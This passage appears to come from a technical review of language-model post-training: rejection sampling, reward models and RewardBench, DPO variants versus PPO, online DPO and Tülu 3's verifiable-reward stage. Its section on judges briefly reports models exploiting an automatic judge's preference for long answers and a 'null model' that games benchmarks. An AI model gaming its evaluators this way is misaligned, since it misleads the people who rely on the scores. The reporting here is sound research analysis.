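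Meta then sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from the best available chatbot and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For some prompts, it sampled from a model specialized in the relevant skill, such as coding. Meta combined the selected answers with other synthetic data and a little human-written material, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture. It then applied DPO, mainly using the newest comparisons because their answers were most like the current model's. Finally, it averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

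Meta had tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing at this size and did better, especially on tests of precise instruction following. It changed the DPO loss to ignore formatting tokens, which appear in both answers and so receive contradictory signals, and added a small SFT term to stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely. Lambert and Timbers (2026) point out in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that the recipe has no online reinforcement learning, since the reward model serves only as a filter.

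Simplicity also made the work easier to divide. According to a member of the post-training team quoted in Interconnects, people working on coding, math and other skills could experiment separately and feed their data into the same loop.

Filtering lowered benchmark scores when Meta kept only the coding answers that an earlier Llama model rated perfect for correctness and style. The filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts because their answers seldom earned perfect ratings. Meta restored the balance by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

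### How much of the spread was Meta's doing?

Both Llama reports cite Anthropic's 2022 work for the selection step, and RAFT had already described the whole cycle of selection and fine-tuning before Llama 2 appeared. Meta showed that the method worked in a major chatbot and described it in enough detail for others to follow.

By mid-2024 other companies were publishing similar recipes. Lambert argued in Interconnects that reports from Meta, NVIDIA and Apple showed a "new default recipe" with synthetic data, heavy filtering and several rounds of training. He described Apple's version of rejection sampling as very similar to Meta's. Apple had many models write answers to each prompt and kept the best. Apple may have copied Meta, but a company with a good reward model could easily have arrived at the same idea on its own.

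The evidence that open recipes spread rejection sampling is weaker. In the same post, Lambert wrote that repeated rounds of RLHF were "largely not reproduced in the open community". *Tülu 3* cites RAFT alongside work from Meta and NVIDIA, but introduces rejection sampling as a method used for frontier models. On this evidence, Meta's reports were mainly responsible for spreading the method, while RAFT and RSO contributed experiments that took little compute and a clearer account of how it works.

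### Why open groups left it out

Sampling many answers per prompt takes a lot of compute. Ai2's Tülu 3 had almost a million examples for supervised fine-tuning. At Meta's rate of 10 to 30 answers per prompt, that would mean 10 to 30 million answers, or roughly 3 to 9 billion tokens if each answer were 300 tokens long. A reward model would then have to score them all, and both steps would be repeated in the next round. Meta used a memory-saving technique to more than double its sampling speed. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert estimates that Llama 3.1's post-training cost over $50 million and involved about 200 people, compared with more than $1 million for Tülu 3.

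Copying a stronger model was also easier. An open group training an 8-billion-parameter model could ask GPT-4o for one answer, and it would probably be better than the best of 30 from the group's own model. Meta saw a similar pattern. Its 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on a larger model's answers, but the 405B model gained nothing from its own coding answers, and sometimes got worse, until Meta began checking them by running the code. Dong and colleagues had found a similar effect at a much smaller scale, where the older 2.7B GPT-Neo reached a reward of 0.74 when trained on LLaMA's selected answers and 0.21 when trained on its own. Rejection sampling is most valuable to developers that have no better model to learn from, and open groups were rarely in that position.

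Ai2 tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3. The team sampled several new answers to each SFT prompt, had a reward model or another language model choose the best, and used the discarded answers to make preference pairs. *Tülu 3* reports that the team left the method out of the final recipe because the gains were minimal for the computing required. It also reports that strong judges were vital and that publicly available models could struggle to pick the best answer.

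Results were much better when the judge could also choose the original answer from the dataset. People or stronger models had written many of those originals, so this suggests that the new samples were often worse than what Ai2 already had. The discussion gives no scores, and the team left a deeper investigation for later, so this is evidence only that rejection sampling didn't suit Ai2's situation. A few weeks later, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that rejection sampling had not been studied well, but that excellent post-training was possible without it. As Tülu 3's lead author, he was drawing largely on the same experience.

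### Better public reward models

Inaccurate reward models were a serious obstacle in 2023. *Llama 2* compares Meta's reward models with public ones on Meta's own helpfulness preference data. Open Assistant's reward model agreed with the annotators 53.8% of the time, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4 agreed 58.6% of the time, and Meta's helpfulness model, which Meta never released, agreed 63.2% of the time. Meta's model was trained on judgments from the same annotators, so it should have had some advantage.

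UltraRM, released with the UltraFeedback dataset, was a clear improvement. Cui and colleagues trained it from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on UltraFeedback and three sets of human preferences, then measured how often it agreed with people on four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF (helpful) | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
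| SteamSHP | 55.4 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Ziya (7B) | 61.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| Open Assistant | 67.6 | – | 71.8 | 53.9 |
| UltraRM, UltraFeedback only (13B) | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Meta's helpfulness model (70B, unreleased) | 72.0 | – | 75.5 | 80.0 |

UltraRM came close to Meta's much larger model on two of the three datasets used to test both. But UltraRM had trained on data from the sources of three of its four test datasets, so the fourth, WebGPT, is the fairest test. On WebGPT, it beat the best public alternative by 2.6 points. Some of its other leads may be overstated, because Cui's team measured SteamSHP at 51.6% on Stanford's SHP data, while Meta had measured it at 75.7%.

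UltraRM was also effective at choosing answers. The team's chatbot, UltraLM-13B, won 76.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with one answer per prompt, 84.6% with the better of two and 91.5% with the best of 16. PPO with the same reward model scored 86.3%. As in WebGPT, selection can beat reinforcement learning if users can wait for the model to generate 16 answers. However, as with Zephyr, GPT-4 both labeled the preference data and judged the comparisons.

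The Chinese AI developer Skywork took the next large step. Its 2024 paper *Skywork-Reward* describes two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, trained on only about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public datasets. Skywork released both the models and the pairs. In 2025 it released *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a series of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs that people and language models selected and labeled together.

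### RewardBench

By then developers had a common test for reward models, *RewardBench*, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington published in March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, chat where the wrong answer is designed to mislead, safety, and reasoning about math and code. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

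Scores rose quickly, from about 81% for the best model when the benchmark came out to almost 94% for Skywork's 27B model that September. Skywork's training data turned out to overlap with some of the test prompts, so the company removed nearly 5,000 pairs and retrained its models. The retrained models scored slightly higher than before, so the overlap probably didn't cause their lead.

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues made the test harder. Most of its prompts are new and come from real users, while many other tests reuse prompts from existing benchmarks. The new version covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the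 first version.

Choosing among four answers is closer to what rejection sampling requires than choosing between two. If a reward model judged 90% of pairs correctly and its errors were independent, it would rank a good answer above three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³), and above fifteen bad ones 21% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the good answer has the same score in every comparison, but accuracy on pairs still overstates how reliably a reward model can pick a good answer from a larger set.

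Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high benchmark score predicts useful results. In best-of-n sampling, higher-scoring reward models generally picked better answers. But in PPO, reward models built from a different base model than the one being trained often gave poor results even when they scored well. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found that better-scoring reward models barely helped PPO.

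Ai2 also had discouraging results with Skywork's data. For Tülu 3, the team trained a reward model on the public preference pairs, then on math preferences, and used it to label new pairs of answers during DPO training. According to *Tülu 3*, this improved results on grade-school math little or not at all and worsened them on the harder MATH benchmark. Good preference data for general conversation evidently did not guarantee a reward model that could improve math performance.

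### Rejection sampling for reasoning

Math and programming problems avoid much of the difficulty with reward models, because a program can check the answers. Rejection sampling then keeps the correct solutions. Its main weakness is that it discards the wrong ones. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten attempts yield only two solutions to train on, on average. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, ten attempts contain a correct solution less than 10% of the time, so hard problems rarely enter the training data. Reinforcement learning can also use the failures, by making them less likely.

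In practice, the difference can be small. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues compared RAFT on math problems with PPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. RAFT performed nearly as well as both. The researchers attributed most of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning to discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong, which RAFT does automatically. But training only on correct answers quickly made the model's attempts less varied, so RAFT improved faster at first and then fell behind. Several of the researchers had also created RAFT, though the results don't especially favor it.

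Many developers now use rejection sampling between rounds of reinforcement learning. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance did this for a model that reasons about text and images. After each round, the team gave the new model additional hard problems and kept the answers that an automatic check confirmed as correct. It then removed answers with endless repetition or excessive deliberation and added the rest to the SFT data for the next version. A better SFT model led to a better model after reinforcement learning, and the team had completed four rounds when it published the report.

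DeepSeek-R1 was also fine-tuned on selected answers between two stages of reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers found a related pattern in MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. Its developers trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Other 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, combine specialists differently. The general model writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplies a target probability for every token, so the model can learn even from a poor answer.

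## What did the shared baseline do to research on preference methods?

After Zephyr, researchers had a ready-made way to test new preference methods. They fine-tuned a base model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraChat, trained one copy on UltraFeedback with DPO and another with the new method, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Meng, Xia and Chen followed Zephyr's pipeline in *SimPO* (2024), using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a newer set of 500 technical requests, and encouraged others to adopt the same settings. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same setup and called it standard. In August 2026, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* still compared DPO runs on UltraFeedback, though with newer models of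 3 and 4 billion parameters.

The shared baseline made experiments cheap to run and results easy to compare. Because it fixed the model, the data and the judge, the loss function was the easiest thing left to change. Researchers published at least 20 variations on DPO's loss, but later comparisons suggest that the loss mattered less than most of what they had held constant.

### Changing the loss

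According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a similar algorithm called SLiC-HF came out before DPO but didn't catch on, whereas DPO "catalyzed an entire academic movement". Most of the methods from that movement can be written in the same terms as DPO. Let ρ(y) be the log-ratio log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), which measures how much likelier answer y has become since SFT. DPO's loss depends on β times the gap ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected) and keeps falling as the gap grows.

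IPO (identity preference optimization) gives the gap a target:

loss = ( ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected) − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. In the moon-landing example, the log-ratios were +2 and −3, so the gap was already 5. IPO would leave the gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs, and a product can collect these marks with a thumbs-up button. The loss is −λ·σ( β·ρ(y) − z ) for a good answer and −λ·σ( z − β·ρ(y) ) for a bad one, where λ is a weight and z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the SFT model. The loss on a good answer falls only if the answer gains more probability than this overall drift would explain.

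ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) removes both the frozen copy of the model and the separate SFT stage. Its loss adds ordinary SFT on the chosen answer to a comparison of odds:

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ · log σ( log[ p(chosen) / (1 − p(chosen)) ] − log[ p(rejected) / (1 − p(rejected)) ] )

Here p(y) is the typical probability of one token in the answer (the geometric mean), so long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

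SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the frozen copy. It compares the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to win by a margin γ. With |y| for the number of tokens in answer y, the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen | x) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected | x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues argued that scoring answers by the model's own average probability fits how people use a model, since it generates text without a frozen copy. After DPO training, the model gave the chosen answer a lower average probability than the rejected one in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly.

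Length-normalized DPO, which Ai2 later used for Tülu 3, takes the division by length from SimPO but keeps the frozen copy:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) · ρ(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · ρ(rejected) )

The division matters because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio of a 300-token answer rises by about 3 and that of a 100-token answer by about 1. When chosen answers tend to be longer, a model can widen the gap by favoring length. Averages per token are smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. Suppose the moon-landing answers had 50 and 100 tokens. Their average log-ratios would be 0.04 and −0.03, and a β of 5 would give a margin of 0.35, while the usual 0.1 would give 0.007.

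### Did the new losses help?

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared them all on the shared setup. The table shows some of their results. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
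| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 7.7 |

SimPO won clearly on two of the three benchmarks, and the other new losses mostly did no better than DPO. Length normalization was the most important part of SimPO. Without it, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive.

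Gorbatovski and colleagues found much smaller differences. They gave every method the same separate SFT stage and a β to tune, then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0 with DPO, 19.1 with IPO, 20.9 with ORPO and 21.5 with SimPO, each with a margin of error of about two points. ORPO gained most from this setup. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.8 in its original one-stage form to 24.1 with SFT done first and removed from the loss, level with DPO's 23.4. Merging the two stages had been ORPO's main selling point, but it seems to have hurt the method's performance.

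At this size, it did matter whether a loss compares two answers or pushes each answer up or down separately. The four losses that compare answers all beat the other four, which scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard. The pattern was weak with a 3B model and absent on the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts, where seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared preference losses on grade-school math instead of chat benchmarks, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times each with DPO and 19 other losses. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, though ORPO led it by four points and missed significance only because Li applied a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, but with a 7B model it came first, scoring 85.8% to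 DPO's 83.9%. Li puts the value of choosing a better loss at about one point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's lead or SimPO's deficit. It is safer to conclude that a ranking of losses at one model size and on one task is little help in predicting the ranking at another size or on another task. *DPO Unchained* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the many near-ties, showing that prominent variants are very close to DPO within a much larger family of possible losses.

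Tuning probably accounts for much of the disagreement between papers, and readers can't easily check it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* describes two runs, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their loss curves were almost indistinguishable, but the models had drifted from the starting model by substantially different amounts.

### Judges that liked long answers

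The benchmarks also had problems. AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 requests. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily the length of answers could change the win rate. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, while instructing it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

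Their correction fits a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(model wins) = σ( quality + φ · tanh( length difference / s ) + difficulty )

The first term is specific to the model, and the last reflects how well it handles the particular request. The middle term is the effect of length, where s is the typical variation in length difference and tanh makes each additional word count for less. The corrected win rate sets this middle term to zero, which estimates how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. If the other two terms add up to −0.5, φ is 1, and the answer is longer than the baseline's by s, the judge would prefer it 56% of the time, and the corrected figure would be 38%.

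After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF dropped furthest, which Dubois and colleagues say is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The drop also means that some of the progress open groups had reported since Zephyr probably came only from longer answers.

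MT-Bench has a different weakness. With only 80 questions, it barely distinguishes one preference method from another. In the table above, Llama models whose AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by almost ten points score within 0.4 points of each other on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues thought such small gaps might be random.

Correcting for length didn't make the judge reliable in other ways. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request. It scored 86.5% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. A high score alone therefore can't establish that a model is good. But the researchers set out to cheat, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models got high scores the same way.

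SimPO is a more typical case. Meng and colleagues' best model, based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had a corrected win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo. In the Chatbot Arena, where people vote, the model ranked 25th, up from 36th for the Gemma model it started from. Voters preferred the new model to the original, but they did not rank it at the top of the field, as AlpacaEval 2 had.

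### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by keeping the model and the loss fixed and changing the data. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried both its overall grades and the average of its four separate ratings. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows some of the results.

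| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four ratings averaged | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall grade | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
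| StackExchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback did best, ahead of datasets up to eight times its size. The leaked TruthfulQA questions may have helped, since the truthfulness category is TruthfulQA, but even without that category UltraFeedback improves the SFT model's average by 2.5 points, while HH-RLHF lowers it slightly. The community's default dataset was therefore a good choice among those available in mid-2024. Votes from the Chatbot Arena hurt performance most, mainly by cutting the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because visitors to the site preferred answers that a safety test would penalize.

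The model learned few facts from any of the datasets. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of one another, and most of the gains were in truthfulness and following instructions.

The team then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same preference pairs for both. PPO had the higher average every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). It did better on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). PPO models were also much more likely to work through a math problem step by step, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning. The paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO when the team repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, but its results show the opposite. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model.

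Better reward models did little to improve the average scores of models trained with PPO. A 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback scored 61.0 on RewardBench, and PPO with it produced a model averaging 62.2. Training the reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its RewardBench score to 79.8, but the resulting PPO model averaged 61.6. A 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average to 62.8, mostly by increasing the grade-school math score from 53 to 58. When the prompts for PPO also came from that math benchmark's training set, the math score reached 62, compared with 46 after SFT.

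These results give a small laboratory a reasonable case for using DPO, since the best and worst datasets were 9.5 points apart and switching to PPO added less than one point.

### When PPO pulls ahead

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much larger differences. They wanted to know why models trained with DPO led academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Part of the answer was that PPO had been poorly configured. With a small batch size of 64, PPO reduced a 34B coding model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. When the team rescaled the training signal within each batch, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the normally frozen copy to follow the model, the success rate rose to 44.4%. An open group that had tried PPO with ordinary settings could easily have concluded that the algorithm itself was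 at fault.

On a harder set of competitive programming problems, the same 34B model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, and none after DPO. Many of the programs it wrote after DPO were meaningless fragments. The gap was modest in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

A toy example in the paper shows how DPO can go wrong. Suppose a model can give three answers. The SFT model gives the first two equally often and never gives the third, and the only recorded preference is for the first over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, wherever the remaining probability goes. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO's KL penalty rules that model out because it applies to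 answers the model itself generates. Real training starts from the SFT model and changes it gradually, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but the fragments of code suggest the problem can occur in practice.

The two studies gave PPO different kinds of feedback. For programming, Xu and colleagues ran each program against tests, so the reward was nearly perfect. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO used.

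*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should matter. With unlimited data, RLHF and DPO reach the same result if the reward model can represent people's true preferences and the language model can represent the ideal behavior. If only the reward model can, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and can do better, because it learns the right scores and then finds the best behavior the language model can produce. If only the language model can, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF loses information by passing the preferences through a poor reward model. If both models fall short in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well.

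This fits the experiments fairly well. PPO won easily on code, where tests provide a strong reward. PPO and DPO almost tied in Ivison's main comparison, which used reward and language models of the same size, trained from the same starting point.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has a further advantage when data is limited and the true reward depends on only a few features of an answer. In their simplified setting, with n samples and d features of which k matter, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a suitable reward model's error is roughly k·log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 for DPO and 69 for the reward model. The constants omitted from these formulas could change that ratio a good deal, but DPO clearly needs more data in such cases.

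### What the baseline encouraged

The strongest argument for the shared baseline is that it let researchers check one another's claims. A new loss tested on its own model and dataset can look like an improvement for many reasons besides the loss itself. Meng's and Gorbatovski's teams could rerun a whole family of losses in one setup and show that many of the published advantages disappeared after tuning. Ivison's team could rank datasets only because DPO was stable and took little compute, so they could hold it constant while changing the data.

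The experiments also needed little enough compute for a university to run them. Li's study took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours. Universities could also run PPO, at least on small models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, reports that one PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs, using open data and open code. Convenience is therefore a better explanation than compute alone for why so much research stayed with DPO. Researchers can try a new loss by changing a few lines of code, whereas they have to generate and label new data, and training on a model's own answers requires software that alternates between generating answers and updating the model.

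The case against the baseline is that it led researchers to focus on changes to the loss, most of which had small effects. In Li's math tests, online reinforcement learning beat DPO by about nine points, far more than most changes to the loss did. Better data helped even the best SimPO model. To build it, Meng and colleagues had the Gemma model write its own answers and used a stronger reward model to choose between them. They found that this reward model gave significantly better results than the weaker one used in their main tests with instruction-tuned models. A paper that presented this mainly as a result about data would have had no standard benchmark table for comparison.

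We can't know what researchers would have done without the shared setup. Some might have worked on data or multi-round training, and others might not have been able to afford work on preference methods at all. Researchers were also free to depart from the baseline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which came out weeks after Tülu 2, reported that several rounds of DPO with fresh answers beat a single round on existing data, according to both a reward model and GPT-4. But its method took longer to become routine than DPO had.

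### Online DPO as a test

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but replaces the fixed dataset with answers generated during training, so it is a good test of whether researchers were changing the right part of the method. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a version by Shangmin Guo and colleagues. At each step, the model in training writes two answers to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and DPO updates the model on that pair. The data stays on-policy throughout, meaning the model learns only from its own answers.

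Xu and colleagues had tested a slower version that generated new answers once per round. On a safety dataset, a model trained with ordinary DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, because the preference data was so different from what the model had learned to write. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, scored by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, level with PPO, though the PPO model was more helpful. No change of loss on the shared baseline had as large an effect. In programming, however, the 34B model solved only 3.2% of the competitive problems after repeated rounds, still well below its score after SFT.

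Once a model writes its own training answers, the next obvious improvement is to choose which ones to label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the pairs of answers whose implicit DPO rewards differed most. It almost never produced a higher win rate than picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough that random pairs contain most of what there is to learn. They didn't compare online with offline DPO, so their result supports on-policy data only indirectly. It suggests that refining the selection, like refining the loss, is a poor use of effort once the model being trained writes the answers.

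Selecting the pairs helped in one case. Gemma 2B, the weakest model in the study, sometimes collapsed during safety training with random pairs, losing about 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks on average. With selected pairs, its scores stayed almost unchanged.

The same experiments also had the old problem with judges. When a small, weak reward model both supplied the labels and measured the results, some models won more than 90% of their comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Most papers on the shared baseline looked only at the win rate, and by that measure these models would have counted as successes.

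## How did reinforcement learning return to open recipes?

A program that checks answers can replace the reward model in reinforcement learning, as it can in rejection sampling. Ai2 named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and made it the last stage of Tülu 3, the recipe it released in November 2024. The stage raised scores on the tasks it targeted but barely changed the average. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Open groups spent 2025 trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and some found that one popular family of models improved even when the rewards were random.

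### Tülu 3's prompts and example answers

The Tülu 3 team listed the skills on which open models trailed commercial ones, such as math, coding and following precise instructions, and collected prompts for each. The team used only public datasets with clear licenses, so it replaced ShareGPT with WildChat, another large set of real chatbot conversations.

GPT-4o wrote new prompts for skills that public data covered poorly. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write thousands of problems, so each request to GPT-4o included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". This produced about 220,000 math problems, 35,000 programming exercises and 30,000 prompts with a requirement that a program can check, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4o also wrote the math solutions, and Anthropic's Claude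 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs, so Tülu 3 still depended on distillation from commercial models.

The team chose 939,344 prompts for SFT. It first built a separate mixture for each skill to see how high the score could go, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result to improve the skills that lagged. Removing one type of data from the final mixture mostly hurt the matching skill. Without the math data, the 8B model's score on grade-school problems (GSM8K) fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the persona-based data, its score on IFEval, a test of 25 kinds of checkable instruction, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same.

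### Preference pairs, including the model's own answers

The 8B model then trained on 271,409 preference pairs. Ai2 made most of them with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method, in which newer models wrote the answers and GPT-4o rated them. The original UltraFeedback dataset supplied 41,635 of the prompts, without the TruthfulQA questions. In 19,444 pairs, the Tülu 3 SFT model had written one of the answers, so part of the data was on-policy. Adding such answers raised the average score more than using other models' answers alone.

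About 20,000 pairs used a different method to train precise instruction following. GPT-4o relaxed one requirement in a request, and the answer to the easier request became the rejected answer to the original. If the original asked for an explanation of the moon landing in exactly three sentences, a clear five-sentence explanation could be the rejected answer. The two answers then differ mainly in whether they follow the instruction.

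Adding prompts improved the average score, but it hardly changed when the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up the existing answers in new ways. The choice of judge also mattered little. Models trained on labels from five judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, and the model trained on labels from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.1 points below the one trained on GPT-4o's.

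To choose an algorithm, the team trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback alone.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only (starting point) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model, and Ai2 adopted it. But the comparison is limited evidence about the algorithms, because length-normalized DPO was run six times, with scores that differed by more than ten points, and ordinary DPO only once. The best length-normalized run made one pass through the data, while the same settings with three passes scored 53.4. The ordinary DPO run also made three passes, so it might have gained as much from stopping earlier.

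In a later test with the team's own preference data, PPO performed slightly worse than DPO. It also used about 14 times as much machine time, taking about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. *Tülu 3* acknowledges that more tuning could have helped PPO, but because of the extra machine time, the team kept DPO for preference training and used PPO only in the last stage.

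### A program instead of a reward model

RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF and replaces the reward model's score with a check:

v(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), where v is 10 if answer y is correct and 0 if it isn't

Here π₀ is the model after DPO. For a grade-school math problem, the program compares the last number in the response with the correct answer. For an instruction, it checks whether the response meets the stated requirement. It could count the sentences in an explanation of the moon landing but couldn't tell whether a six-year-old would understand them, so RLVR suits only some tasks. The program also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

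Ai2 used 29,946 prompts, about half of them math problems and half instructions with checkable requirements. The PPO run for the 8B model took 65 hours on eight GPUs. Adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier and lowered the gain on grade-school math. Weakening the penalty for drifting from π₀ usually lowered the model's score across the full set of tests, as also happens when models are trained against reward models.

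The table shows the 8B model's results after each stage. The team used the development tests while designing the recipe and ran the unseen tests only on finished models. The two five-test averages cover the same five skills.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 development tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Five development tests | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Five unseen tests | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
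| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFEval-OOD (new kinds of instruction) | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

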